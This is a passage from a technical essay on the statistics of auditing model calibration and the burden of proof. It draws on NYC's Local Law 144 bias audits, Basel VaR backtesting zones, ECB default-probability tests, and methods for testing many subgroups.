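Cen and Alur's main example is New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023. It bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The audit measures selection rates rather than calibration. For each sex and racial group, the auditor reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group.

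Cen and Alur write that the law mandates a "statistically significant" audit without naming the null hypothesis. They argue that if the null is that the tool complies, employers gain by releasing as little data as possible. They add that an audit could then never produce statistically significant evidence that a tool complies, because a significant result can only be evidence against the null.

The rule itself requires less than this. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) mentions a "statistically significant bias audit" only in its section on data. Auditors must normally use historical data from real applicants, but they may use other data, such as invented applicants, if "insufficient historical data is available" to conduct such an audit. The rule does not specify a null hypothesis, a significance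 level or a pass mark. In one of its worked examples, an impact ratio of 1.00 is based on four applicants. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the department has set no specific requirement for statistical significance. It also says that the law does not require employers to act on the results.

Cen and Alur overstate the requirement, but they are right that the phrase has no definite meaning without a null. In another of the rule's examples, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. US enforcement agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The same data give three different p-values, here from the normal approximation:

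| Null hypothesis | p-value |
|---|---|
| The tool selects both groups at the same rate | 0.009 |
| The impact ratio is at least 0.8 | 0.78 |
| The impact ratio is at most 0.8 | 0.22 |

The result is significant evidence against equal treatment, but it does not settle whether the tool satisfies the four-fifths rule.

The presumption also determines who is disadvantaged when data are missing. The rule's example mentions a further 250 applicants of unknown sex or race. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) calculates bounds for such cases by assuming that all the unknown applicants belong to one group and that the tool selected either all or none of them. The selection rate for Black applicants could then be anywhere from 170/640 to 420/640, and their impact ratio anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. A larger sample with the same share of missing data would not narrow this range.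 If the law presumed non-compliance and used the worst case for missing data, employers would have a reason to collect the data.

Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 83% of them, sex or race was missing for some applicants. Where the audits disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the worst-case assumption. Some auditors who used test data generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. These findings fit the claim that employers disclose little when nothing forces them to. But 53% of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so many employers did publish unfavourable figures.

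The law is a poor test of the incentive argument because an unfavourable audit has no direct consequences and employers who don't publish an audit face little risk. The state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The EU's AI Act doesn't name a null or a margin either. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and their instructions for use to state the accuracy metrics, but it doesn't mention calibration. The Act does place a burden on providers, who must show that a system meets the requirements before they put it on the market. It also presumes that a system complies if it follows the harmonised European standards, so those standards could supply a null and a margin for calibration.

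### Choosing the presumption

With no data at all, the verdict is simply the presumption, and the costs of the two possible mistakes show which one is better. Let π be the share of submitted models that are unacceptable, B the cost of passing one of them and G the cost of failing an acceptable one. Passing an untested model costs πB on average, and failing it costs (1 − π)G. The regulator should therefore presume non-compliance if

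π > G/(B + G).

If passing a bad model does nine times as much harm as failing a good one, the threshold for presuming non-compliance is a 10% chance that the model is bad. A regulator who thinks that one model in five is bad should therefore presume non-compliance.

Regulators of radioactive sites have had to decide who bears the burden of proof. EPA's *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Site Investigation Manual (MARSSIM)* (2026), which US agencies share, covers how to show that a site is clean enough to release. It tells planners to consider the consequences of decision errors and set limits on them before collecting data. Abelquist (2006), in *Advanced MARSSIM Topics*, gives the null hypothesis for the final survey as "Residual radioactivity exceeds the release criteria", so the party that wants the site released must provide the evidence. According to EPA (2025), the agency's science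 advisers also support including the opposite presumption, that a site meets the criteria until proven otherwise. EPA (2015) explains that when surveys of materials and equipment collect too little data, more clean items fail if contamination is presumed, and more contaminated items pass if cleanliness is presumed.

A presumption can also depend on earlier evidence. The European *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* starts field studies from the assumption that a pesticide harms bees, because earlier, simpler assessments have not excluded the risk. An auditor of AI models could first run a simple test of exact calibration and put the burden of proof on the provider only if the model fails. This would not work if the first test used so little data that badly calibrated models usually passed.

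The ability to collect data also matters in assigning the burden, because the party that bears it has a reason to collect more. A company that sells a language model can check a few hundred answers at little cost, so it can reasonably bear the burden. But a small research group with a model for a disease that affects 1% of patients might need more than a thousand patients to rule out a true risk of 2%, and a presumption of non-compliance could keep a good model out of use for years.

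Once a model is in use, outcomes accumulate and withdrawing the model disrupts the people who rely on it. Both are reasons to presume compliance, provided the auditor can see the outcomes. A regulator might therefore ask the provider to prove calibration before release and the auditor to prove miscalibration before withdrawal. The drawback is that two equally doubtful models would get different verdicts if one reached the market before the rule took effect.

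In 1985, the statistician Irwin Bross argued that it is much harder to prove a substance safe than to prove it hazardous, and Steven Millard took up the comparison in the same journal two years later. For calibration, the difficulty depends on how far the model is from the limit. Suppose again that the rule requires a model with an output of 0.9 to be right at least 85% of the time. For 80% power at the 5% level, it takes about 280 outcomes to show that a calibrated model complies, and about 340 to show that a model right 80% of the time does not. Showing a violation is no easier here, because both models are five percentage points from the limit. A model that is right only 70% of the time is much further from the limit, so about 42 outcomes are enough to show that it fails. A calibrated model is always five points inside the limit, so showing that it complies always takes about 280.

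*Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* argues that risk assessors' main task is to estimate risks, not to test hypotheses. On this view, an auditor would publish a confidence interval for the calibration error and leave the decision to others. That suits customers who will use the model for different purposes. But a regulator who must license or refuse a model still needs a default for when the interval includes the margin.

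### A 5% test is not a standard of proof

The comparison with courts can mislead people about how strong the evidence is. A civil court typically decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, given the evidence, but the size of a test does not measure how likely a claim is to be true.

Suppose providers submit 1,000 models that always output 0.9. Of these, 100 are calibrated, and 900 are right just under 85% of the time and so fail the requirement. The auditor presumes non-compliance, tests each model on 100 outcomes and passes those with at least 92 right answers. About 25 of the non-compliant models pass, as do about 32 of the calibrated ones. About 44% of the models that pass are therefore non-compliant, even though fewer than 5% of the non-compliant models pass. A model with exactly 92 right answers has a p-value of 0.028, but this does not mean there is a 97% probability that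 it complies, because that probability also depends on how many of the submitted models are non-compliant.

The size of the test also determines how much the presumption matters. With 100 outcomes and a size of 5%, the auditor can show non-compliance if the model gets 78 or fewer right, and the provider can show compliance if it gets 92 or more right. From 79 to 91, the verdict depends on the presumption. With 500 outcomes, this range shrinks to between about 82% and 88% right. If the size were 50%, the range would almost disappear, because both tests would depend on whether the model got more or less than 85% right. A rule that assigns the burden of proof without fixing a size and a minimum sample does not determine how hard that burden is to meet.

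### Forecasts designed to pass

A provider can also change the forecasts to suit the test. The simplest way is to forecast the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, for every case. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, show that this can produce a much lower estimated ECE than honest forecasting. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster who knows and reports them never gives the same forecast twice, so an ECE that groups cases by their exact forecast compares each forecast with a single outcome, 0 or 1. With 1,000 cases, this forecaster's estimated ECE averages 0.48, while a forecaster who always says 0.5 averages about 0.013, although the true ECE is zero for both. A forecaster who always says 0.51 is miscalibrated but still gets a far lower estimated ECE than the honest one.

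The provider doesn't need to know the base rate. Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the measured error, for any set of outcomes and for all the calibration measures then known. For a binned ECE, this follows from the triangle inequality. After the replacement, the estimate is |Σ(r − Y)|/n, where r is the original forecast and Y is the outcome. This cannot exceed the original estimate, which adds up the absolute totals of r − Y in each bin and divides by n.

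Statistical tests allow for chance, so an honest forecaster would usually pass them, but a provider can still make a miscalibrated model pass by merging its outputs. The model that outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 a hundred times each, with 30, 30 and 90 events respectively, failed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test with a p-value of 0.000003. If the provider replaces every output with 0.5, there are 150 events in 300 cases and the model passes any test of calibration. The merged model is calibrated, so it should pass, but its Brier score is 0.25, worse than the original's 0.19.

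A forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast can do this without any knowledge at all. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that such a forecaster can become calibrated in the long run whatever the outcomes are. One method uses only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1:

1. Call a forecast value z too low if the event has followed it more than a share z + 0.05 of the time, and too high if less than a share z − 0.05.
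2. If some value is neither too low nor too high, or is still unused, forecast that value.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring values where the lower one is too low and the higher one is too high. Such a pair always exists, because 0 can never be too high and 1 can never be too low.
4. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that depend on their past errors.

Let m be the midpoint between the two values. Let A be the number of events after the lower forecast in excess of a share m, and B the shortfall of events after the higher forecast below a share m. The forecaster picks the lower value with probability B/(A + B). Apart from a term of at most 1, the expected change in A² + B² after an outcome Y is

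[B/(A + B)] × 2A(Y − m) − [A/(A + B)] × 2B(Y − m) = 0.

The outcome cancels, so the forecaster does not need to predict it. After n forecasts, the squared excesses over all eleven values add up to at most n on average. The average gap between forecast and observed frequency is then at most

0.05 + √(11/n),

which is 0.083 after 10,000 forecasts and 0.053 after a million. A finer grid brings the limit closer to zero. The guarantee holds even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the outcomes, as long as the opponent cannot see the random choice first.

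This method does not help a provider whose model must answer a fixed set of questions before learning any outcomes. It could work for daily forecasts, or for a service that adjusts its probabilities as results arrive. If the auditor also wants the model to be informative, the rule needs a separate requirement, for instance that the model's Brier score be better by a stated amount than the score from always forecasting the base rate.

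### Truthful calibration measures

Hartline and colleagues call a measure truthful if forecasters get the lowest expected error by reporting the true probabilities. The Brier score is truthful, but it also includes refinement loss. They propose the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), which works as follows:

1. Pick a boundary q between 0 and 1, and divide the cases into those with forecasts below q and those with forecasts of q or more.
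2. Add up the errors r − Y in each group and square each total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by n².
4. Average the result over all values of q.

Write p for the true probability of each case. If the outcomes are independent, the expected squared total for a group is

(Σ(r − p))² + Σp(1 − p).

The first term is zero for an honest forecaster, and the second is the contribution of chance. The second term's total over both groups is the same wherever the boundary falls, so a forecaster cannot reduce it by merging forecasts. A binned ECE, however, adds absolute values, and the contribution of chance grows as the forecasts spread over more bins.

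In the example with true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, the honest forecaster's ATB averages 0.000241 with 1,000 cases, and the constant forecaster's averages 0.000250. The honest forecaster now has the lower expected error, but only by about 4%, and chance can reverse the order in a single audit. With n cases, ATB can also distinguish a calibrated model from one whose smooth calibration error is at least a constant times 1/√n, and no test can improve on that rate.

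A truthful measure doesn't reward a provider for hiding knowledge, but it gives little reward for having it. The constant forecaster's ATB also shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows, so a provider who knows only the base rate can still pass. The truthfulness guarantee applies to the average score, but a provider facing a pass mark wants the best chance of scoring below it, and the forecasts that give it that chance may not be the honest ones.

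## The burden of proof in bank supervision

Banks hold capital to absorb losses, and a bank that trades in financial markets may use its own model to calculate how much it needs. Each day the model produces a value at risk (VaR), an amount that the bank's loss should exceed on only 1% of days. The supervisor later counts the exceptions, which are the days on which the loss was larger than the VaR. This check, called backtesting, tests calibration at a single probability, like the test of the 100 answers at 0.9. The model gives a probability of 0.01 to the event that tomorrow's loss exceeds the VaR, and the supervisor checks whether this happens on 1% of days. If the result is bad, regulations require the bank to hold more capital, and it may lose permission to use its model.

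### Three zones

The rule goes back to the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international standards that countries write into their own law. Its rule assigns a year of about 250 trading days to one of three zones according to the number of exceptions. The bank multiplies its modelled risk by a factor that depends on that number.

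| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The multipliers have halved since 1996, but the penalties are almost the same in proportion to them. Five exceptions still add 13% to the capital requirement, and ten add a third.

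If the model is correct and exceptions are independent, the binomial distribution gives an 89.2% chance of at most four exceptions in 250 days. A correct model therefore falls outside the green zone in 10.8% of years. The following table repeats the calculation for other exception rates. Its results agree with the error probabilities in the 1996 document and in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which accompanies the current rule.

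| True share of days with an exception | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |

The false alarm rate is about twice the 5% that readers might expect from the rule's definition. The yellow zone starts at the first count k for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of k or fewer exceptions. That count is five, and a correct model has a 10.8% chance of five or more exceptions. A conventional 5% test would start the yellow zone at six. This would reduce false alarms to 4.1%, but a model with a true exception rate of 2% would stay in the green zone 62% of the time.

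The Basel Committee writes that accepting models in the green zone carries "only a small chance of erroneously accepting an inaccurate model". That is true of a model with an exception rate of 4%, but a model with a rate of 2%, twice the correct rate, stays in the green zone 44% of the time. If daily results are normally distributed, the VaR of such a model is 12% too low. At the 5% level, four exceptions in 250 days rule out only exception rates above about 3.6%.

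### How five exceptions shift the burden

The null hypothesis is that the model is correct, so a bank in the green zone has nothing to prove. In the yellow zone, the 1996 document puts the burden "on the bank to prove that their model is fundamentally sound", and the bank's multiplier goes up unless it succeeds. To make its case, the bank can, for example, explain each exception or show separate results for each part of its trading business. In the red zone, the increase is automatic except in extraordinary circumstances.

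Five exceptions are weak evidence for such a shift, because they are only 2.7 times as likely with a true exception rate of 2% as with a correct model. If nine banks in ten had correct models and the rest had a rate of 2%, about three-quarters of the banks with exactly five exceptions would have correct models. Nine exceptions are about 45 times as likely with a 2% rate as with a correct model. This supports a penalty that grows with the number of exceptions, and explains why the Basel Committee wanted to hear from a bank before penalising it for what might be bad luck.

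The current rule, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, is stricter on this point. Supervisors "will impose" a higher requirement in the yellow zone, now called amber, and the rule no longer includes the sentence about the burden of proof. The accompanying guidance still advises supervisors, before they act, to encourage the bank to present more information.

The current rule also requires banks to count exceptions twice, once using the actual daily result and once using the result the bank would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions. The larger count determines the zone, so a correct model's probability of leaving the green zone is somewhat higher than the 10.8% in the table. A day for which the bank cannot produce a result or a VaR counts as an exception, so missing data cannot lower the count.

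Each trading desk faces a separate test, which puts the burden of proof almost entirely on the supervisor. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with a standard formula set by regulators. A desk with a correct model would break the limit of 12 about once in 500,000 years, but a desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR on 5% of days would still stay within that limit in 52% of years.

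The multiplier does not fully remove the reward for understating risk. Suppose daily results are normally distributed with mean zero, and capital equals the multiplier times the modelled loss. A bank that scales its forecasts down until it has exceptions on 2% of days reduces its modelled loss by 12%. Its multiplier averages 1.66, which is 9% higher than the 1.53 average for a bank with a correct model, so it still holds about 4% less capital on average. The supervisor's power to forbid the model may therefore deter understatement more than the multiplier does.

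### Exceptions that come together

The binomial calculation assumes that exceptions are independent. In *Elicitability and backtesting*, Nolde and Ziegel (2017) show that independence follows from a stronger form of calibration, which they call conditional calibration. It requires the chance of an exception to be 1% every day, given everything known the day before, so an exception yesterday cannot make one today more likely.

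A model can have the right average rate without meeting this condition. Suppose a bank never adjusts its VaR, and has no exceptions in three calm years but exceptions on 4% of days in a turbulent fourth year. Its average rate is 1%. The bank stays in the green zone for three years and then almost certainly leaves it in the fourth, when accurate forecasts matter most. Counting exceptions over all four years would hide the problem.

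The 1996 document allows leniency in extraordinary cases where a sudden change in markets causes many exceptions at once. This is reasonable if nobody could have adjusted in time. But a cluster of exceptions can also mean that the model is defective because it reacts too slowly.

### What a bank could prove in a year

Nolde and Ziegel point out that banks have an incentive to understate their VaR, so a more prudent null hypothesis would be that the stated VaR is no larger than the true one. The bank would then have to show that its exception rate is below 1%. With 250 days of data this is impossible at the 5% level, because even a model with a rate of exactly 1% has no exceptions in 8.1% of years. The bank would need 299 days without an exception. To have an 80% chance of that, it would need a true exception rate of about 0.07%, which would mean heavily overstating its risk.

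A margin makes the reversed null usable, as it did for the model that outputs 0.9. The table below shows the most exceptions the bank could have and still rule out a given exception rate at the 5% level.

| Rate to rule out | Most exceptions allowed | Chance that a correct model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% or more | 1 | 29% |
| 3% or more | 2 | 54% |
| 4% or more | 4 | 89% |

The last row is the green zone, so the existing rule can also serve as a test that puts the burden of proof on the bank, if the supervisor accepts any rate below 4%. If a rate of 2% is unacceptable, a year of data is too little for either presumption to work well.

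### Comparing the bank's model with a standard one

Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, call a test a traditional backtest if its null hypothesis is that the risk estimates are correct. They object that such a test cannot show which of two models is better. If the bank's model fails, the supervisor falls back on a standard approach that might fail the same test and even be worse than the bank's model.

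They propose testing the bank's model against a standard model under two opposite null hypotheses:

- The bank's model is at least as good as the standard one.
- The bank's model is at most as good as the standard one.

The supervisor gives both models a score each day, where lower is better, and divides the average difference (bank minus standard) by its standard error. At the 5% level, a result below −1.645 rejects the hypothesis that the bank's model is at most as good as the standard one and puts the bank in the green zone. A result above 1.645 rejects the hypothesis that it is at least as good and puts the bank in the red zone. Results in between are yellow, and for these the verdict depends on which hypothesis the supervisor presumes true. Basel's zones instead come from applying a stricter and a looser threshold to the same null hypothesis.

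Supervisors who approve every model outside the red zone have to show that a model is inferior before they can reject it, whereas if they approve only green models, the bank has to show that its model is superior. Fissler and colleagues compare this with the approval of medicines, which depends on clinical trials that compare a medicine with an alternative. The requirement is strict, because a model exactly as good as the standard one would reach the green zone only 5% of the time. It is sensible if the standard model is available to everyone and good enough to use, since the bank then loses little by adopting it.

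### A score that rewards the true risk

The comparison is fair only if a bank gets the best expected score by reporting the true VaR. Statisticians call such a score consistent. For a stated VaR of r and a loss of x, one consistent score is

S(r, x) = 0.01 × r + max(x − r, 0).

If the bank raises r by a small amount h, it adds 0.01h to the score every day and subtracts h on days when the loss x exceeds r. The average change is h × (0.01 − P(x > r)), so the expected score is lowest when the loss exceeds r on 1% of days. The absolute error |x − r| would be a bad score, because its average is lowest when r is the median loss. The median is close to zero for many portfolios, so a bank could get the best score by reporting almost no risk.

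Under the newer rules, capital depends on expected shortfall (ES), the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, although backtesting still counts exceptions to VaR. No consistent score exists for ES alone, but Fissler and Ziegel found scores for VaR and ES together. One of them is

S(r, e, x) = max(x − r, 0)/e + 0.025 × (r/e − 1 + ln e),

where r is the stated VaR at the 97.5% level and e the stated ES. If r is correct, the average of max(x − r, 0) is 0.025 × (ES − r), and the expected score simplifies to 0.025 × (ES/e − 1 + ln e). This is lowest when e equals the true ES.

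In a simulation by Fissler and colleagues, each day's return had a different mean. An informed model used that day's mean in its forecast, while an uninformed model used the correct long-run distribution every day, like the forecaster who always gives a 30% chance of rain. They tested both models on 250 days and repeated this 10,000 times.

| Model and test of its VaR | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
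| Informed, traditional | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Uninformed, traditional | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Informed, against the uninformed model | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| Uninformed, against the informed model | 0% | 12% | 88% |

The traditional test cannot distinguish the two models, because both are calibrated on average. The comparative test almost always distinguishes them, but the difference between these models is unusually large. In simulations by Nolde and Ziegel with more similar models, rankings became reasonably stable only with at least 1,000 days of data, or about four years.

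Nolde and Ziegel also applied six models to the NASDAQ Composite stock index, with forecasts for 10,920 days up to May 2016. A model that assumed normally distributed shocks had an average 99% VaR of 2.36% of the index's value, but losses exceeded its VaR on 2.3% of days. The best-scoring model, which treated extreme losses separately, had an average VaR of 2.81% and exceptions on 1.1% of days. The normal model was in the red zone when compared with each of the other five. If its exceptions were independent, it would still be in Basel's green zone in about 32% of years.

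The supervisor would need to choose a standard model for this test. The standard formula that regulators use as a fallback is unsuitable because it produces no daily forecasts. Nolde and Ziegel suggest a method that rescales past market movements to current volatility. They would keep a calibration test as the first stage and compare only the models that pass it. The supervisor must also fix the scoring function in advance, since different consistent functions can rank imperfect models differently. Jiao, Wang and Zhao (2025) report in *Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures* that researchers have seldom studied comparative backtests for regulation since 2017. Their own versions let supervisors check results as they arrive.

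### Proving that default probabilities are prudent

Banks also estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Under the older Basel II rules, banks must be able to show that default rates are within the expected range and add a margin of conservatism to their estimates. This wording puts the burden of proof on the bank, but the statistical test European supervisors use does the opposite.

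The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, describes the test in its *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019). The null hypothesis, as quoted in Tasche's *Proving prediction prudence* (2020), is that the stated default probability is greater than the true one, so the estimate counts as prudent until there are too many defaults.

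The ECB uses a Jeffreys test, which starts with a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior for the true default probability. After D defaults among N borrowers, the distribution becomes Beta(D + 1/2, N − D + 1/2). The p-value is the probability, under this updated distribution, that the true default probability is below the bank's estimate. Suppose a bank estimates a 2% chance of default for each of 100 borrowers, and four default, twice as many as expected. The p-value is 0.087, so the test does not reject the estimate at the 5% level. With five defaults, the p-value would be 0.029, and the test would reject the estimate.

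Tasche calls a failure to reject an "acquittal" for lack of evidence, and proposes also testing the opposite null hypothesis, that the estimate is not prudent. Rejecting that null would support the bank's claim. In Tasche's example with 100 simulated borrowers, the Jeffreys p-value was 0.23 for the null that the estimates were prudent and 0.77 for the null that they were not. Neither null could be rejected, so the data were inconclusive, but the bank would pass if only the first null, which the ECB uses, were tested.

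Tasche also recommends weighting borrowers by the size of their loans, because a bank can be right about most borrowers and wrong about those with the largest loans. In the same example, defaults exceeded the predictions by 1.9 percentage points with equal weights and by 6.6 points with loan weights. The weighted test rejected prudence at first (p = 0.024), but not after Tasche allowed for the randomness of each borrower's default (p = 0.070). Tasche would accept prudence as proved only if both the weighted and the unweighted test support it, but would raise an alarm if either test rejects it. This again favours caution, but causes more false alarms.

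The Jeffreys test can pass a bank too easily when the burden of proof is on the bank. If a bank gives 100 borrowers a default probability of 2% and none of them defaults, the p-value for the null hypothesis that the estimate is not prudent is 0.044, so the bank would pass at the 5% level. But if the true probability were exactly 2%, there would be no defaults 13% of the time. Under an exact binomial test at the same level, a bank with no defaults would need at least 149 borrowers to pass.

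To prove that it is prudent, a bank also needs to state a default probability above its best estimate. If the true probability is 1% and defaults are independent, it needs to state about 1.4% to have an 80% chance of passing an exact test at the 5% level with 5,000 borrowers, and about 2.6% with 500. The rule would therefore favour large banks. In practice defaults are correlated, because a recession affects many borrowers at once. With a correlation of only 0.01 between any two defaults, the design effect reduces the effective sample from 5,000 borrowers to about 98. A bank would need several years of data to prove much.

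### Why the rules suit banks

Bank supervisors can shift the burden of proof in stages. Under the 1996 rule, a bank had the benefit of the doubt until it reached five exceptions, and it faced an almost automatic penalty at ten. The initial presumption matters less under such a rule than under a single pass mark, and an auditor of AI models could also impose restrictions in steps. The incentive to withhold data, which weakens the case for presuming compliance in other audits, is also smaller here because missing days count against the bank.

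But the rules rely on conditions that other audits may lack. A trading model produces a forecast every day, and the bank knows the outcome by the next day. The supervisor gets about 250 outcomes a year without asking for labelled data, and the bank cannot choose a smaller sample. Even in banking, credit models lack part of this advantage because each default forecast takes a year to check.

Supervisors can also treat overstated risk as a safe error, because a bank that overstates its risk holds more capital than it needs, which costs the bank money but protects its creditors. Jiao and colleagues note that overstatement can cause practical problems too, but supervisors mainly worry about understatement, so a one-sided test makes sense. With a medical model, errors in either direction can harm patients, so an auditor who used the same one-sided test would miss harmful errors in the other direction.

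## Testing many subgroups and testing repeatedly

Auditors often run more than one test on the same model. A medical model may be calibrated overall but not for older patients, so an auditor tests subgroups separately. Outcomes also keep arriving after a model's release, so the auditor tests again every month. Each extra test is another chance to reject a calibrated model. If a model is calibrated in ten subgroups and the auditor runs an independent 5% test in each, the chance of at least one false rejection is 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

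The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests, so each of ten tests has a size of 0.5%. The chance of at least one false rejection is never more than the sum of the chances for each test, so the overall error rate stays at or below 5% even if the subgroups overlap.

The correction reduces power. Suppose a model always outputs 0.9 but is right only 85% of the time in one of the ten subgroups. With 316 outcomes in that subgroup, a 5% two-sided test has 80% power, and a 0.5% test has 55%. Restoring 80% power takes about 520 outcomes per subgroup.

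An auditor who presumes the model is miscalibrated and requires it to pass an equivalence test in every subgroup doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. The same is true of a separate test at each output. But with ten subgroups, 500 outcomes in each and a margin of five points, a calibrated model passes all ten tests only 60% of the time.

Testing repeatedly as data accumulates raises the chance of a false rejection more slowly than running independent tests, because each test shares most of its data with the one before. A calibrated model fails at least one of ten equally spaced tests at the 5% level about 19% of the time, and at least one of a hundred about 37% of the time. If the auditor keeps testing indefinitely, the chance of a false rejection approaches 100%.

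### Searching for a bad subgroup

Twenty yes/no attributes, taken three at a time, define 9,120 subgroups. Even with a Bonferroni correction for that many tests, about 1,100 outcomes per subgroup are enough to detect the same five-point error. Two other problems are harder to solve: each subgroup contains only a fraction of the cases, and the auditor may not have listed the subgroup where the model fails.

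Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, test whether any bad subgroup exists, without listing candidates. Their null hypothesis is

P(|f(X) − P(Y = 1 | X)| > δ) ≤ ε,

which means that the output is off by more than the margin δ for at most a share ε of cases. This is strong calibration with a tolerance, and the main version of the test sets ε to 0. To find out whether a model understates risk somewhere, the auditor proceeds as follows.

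1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On one part, train several models of different kinds to predict the error Y − f(X) from the inputs.
3. Sort the cases in the other part from the largest predicted error to the smallest.
4. Go down the list and add up (Y − f(X) − δ) × predicted error, leaving out cases with a negative predicted error. The test statistic is the highest point that this running sum reaches for any of the error models.
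5. Simulate outcomes that happen with probability f(X) + δ, the worst case under the null hypothesis, and recompute the statistic many times. Reject if the real statistic is above the 95th percentile of the simulated ones.

Suppose the second part has 2,000 cases with an output of 0.4, and the event happens 50% of the time in a subgroup of 200 and 40% of the time elsewhere. With a margin of zero, the total error averages 20 events, which is 0.9 standard deviations for the whole sample but 2.9 for the subgroup. If the error models rank those 200 cases first and predict errors near zero for the rest, the other 1,800 cases add almost no noise, and the test will usually reject.

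Taking the highest point over many error models and cutoffs is a form of multiple testing. The simulation accounts for this by taking the same maximum. Poor error models reduce power but do not cause false rejections, because the auditor trains them on separate data. Feng and colleagues also describe a cross-validated version, which uses all the data for both training and testing but guarantees the 5% limit on false rejections only in large samples.

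In an earlier version of the paper, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) used the cross-validated test to audit a model that predicts death within a year. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 250,000 patients from a San Francisco hospital, and audited it on samples of 4,000 to 8,000 other patients with a margin of 2.5 percentage points. According to the abstract, the new test more than doubled the power of existing methods, but in the results section its rejection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of the other methods. The model understated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. They found little evidence that it overstated risk anywhere.

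The 2024 version replaces this audit with two others. In one, a hospital readmission model overstated risk, apparently for a small subgroup. In the other, a toxic comment classifier understated the risk of toxicity for a much larger share of cases. In the simulations, random forests were poor at finding the errors of another random forest, because it had already picked up the patterns that such models can find. An auditor should therefore include error models that work differently from the model under test.

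Feng and colleagues describe their presumption as "innocent until proven guilty". The opposite presumption would be unworkable for strong calibration because, when no two cases have the same inputs, no amount of data can rule out errors that switch between too high and too low with tiny changes in the inputs.

### How much data many subgroups require

Computer scientists call a model multicalibrated if it is calibrated in every subgroup of a large collection at once. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, studies how many outcomes a regulator needs to estimate a given model's multicalibration error, defined as

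the largest value of Σ |E[h(X) × 1{f(X) = v} × (v − Y)]| over all subgroups,

where the sum runs over the outputs v, and h(X) is 1 inside the subgroup and −1 outside. The answer depends on the collection's VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the subgroups can divide in every possible way. For the 9,120 subgroups above, d is at most 13. For richer collections, such as all subgroups that a large decision tree can define, it can be far higher.

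Estimating the error to within a small amount a takes at least on the order of √d/a² outcomes. Many distinct inputs make the error hard to estimate for a reason similar to the one that makes models with many distinct outputs hard to test. Suppose a model gives the same output for d equally common inputs, and that output is slightly too high for half of them and slightly too low for the rest. The errors can be detected only by comparing outcomes that share an input, and such pairs are rare when d is large.

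Okoroafor also proves that (d + m)/a² outcomes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, for a model with m distinct outputs. The exact requirement for large d is therefore unknown. Testing with a stricter measure, which allows a different subgroup for each output, requires at least on the order of √(md)/a² outcomes when a is small enough. These rates don't give actual sample sizes because their constants are unspecified.

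The measure also gives small subgroups little weight. If a model is off by 20 points for 1% of cases and calibrated for the rest, its multicalibration error is only 0.2 points. Detecting that by estimating the overall error would require a very small a, and therefore a very large sample.

Computation can be an obstacle as well as data. Okoroafor proves that even approximating the ordinary multicalibration error is NP-hard for some collections of subgroups, although the stricter measure is easier to compute. For those collections, building a multicalibrated model can take less computation than checking an existing one.

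Building a multicalibrated model takes a lot of data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that a learner needs on the order of 1/*a*³ outcomes when the number of subgroups may grow as *a* shrinks, compared with 1/*a*² for calibration alone. This result is about learning a model, so it doesn't set a minimum for an auditor who only has to test one.

A similar problem arises when users can adjust a model's outputs in many ways before acting on them. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) measures miscalibration by how much such adjustments could improve decisions, and again finds that the amount of data needed grows at least as fast as the square root of a VC dimension. For some families of adjustments, including all those that change smoothly with the output, no finite sample is enough.

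### Betting against a forecaster

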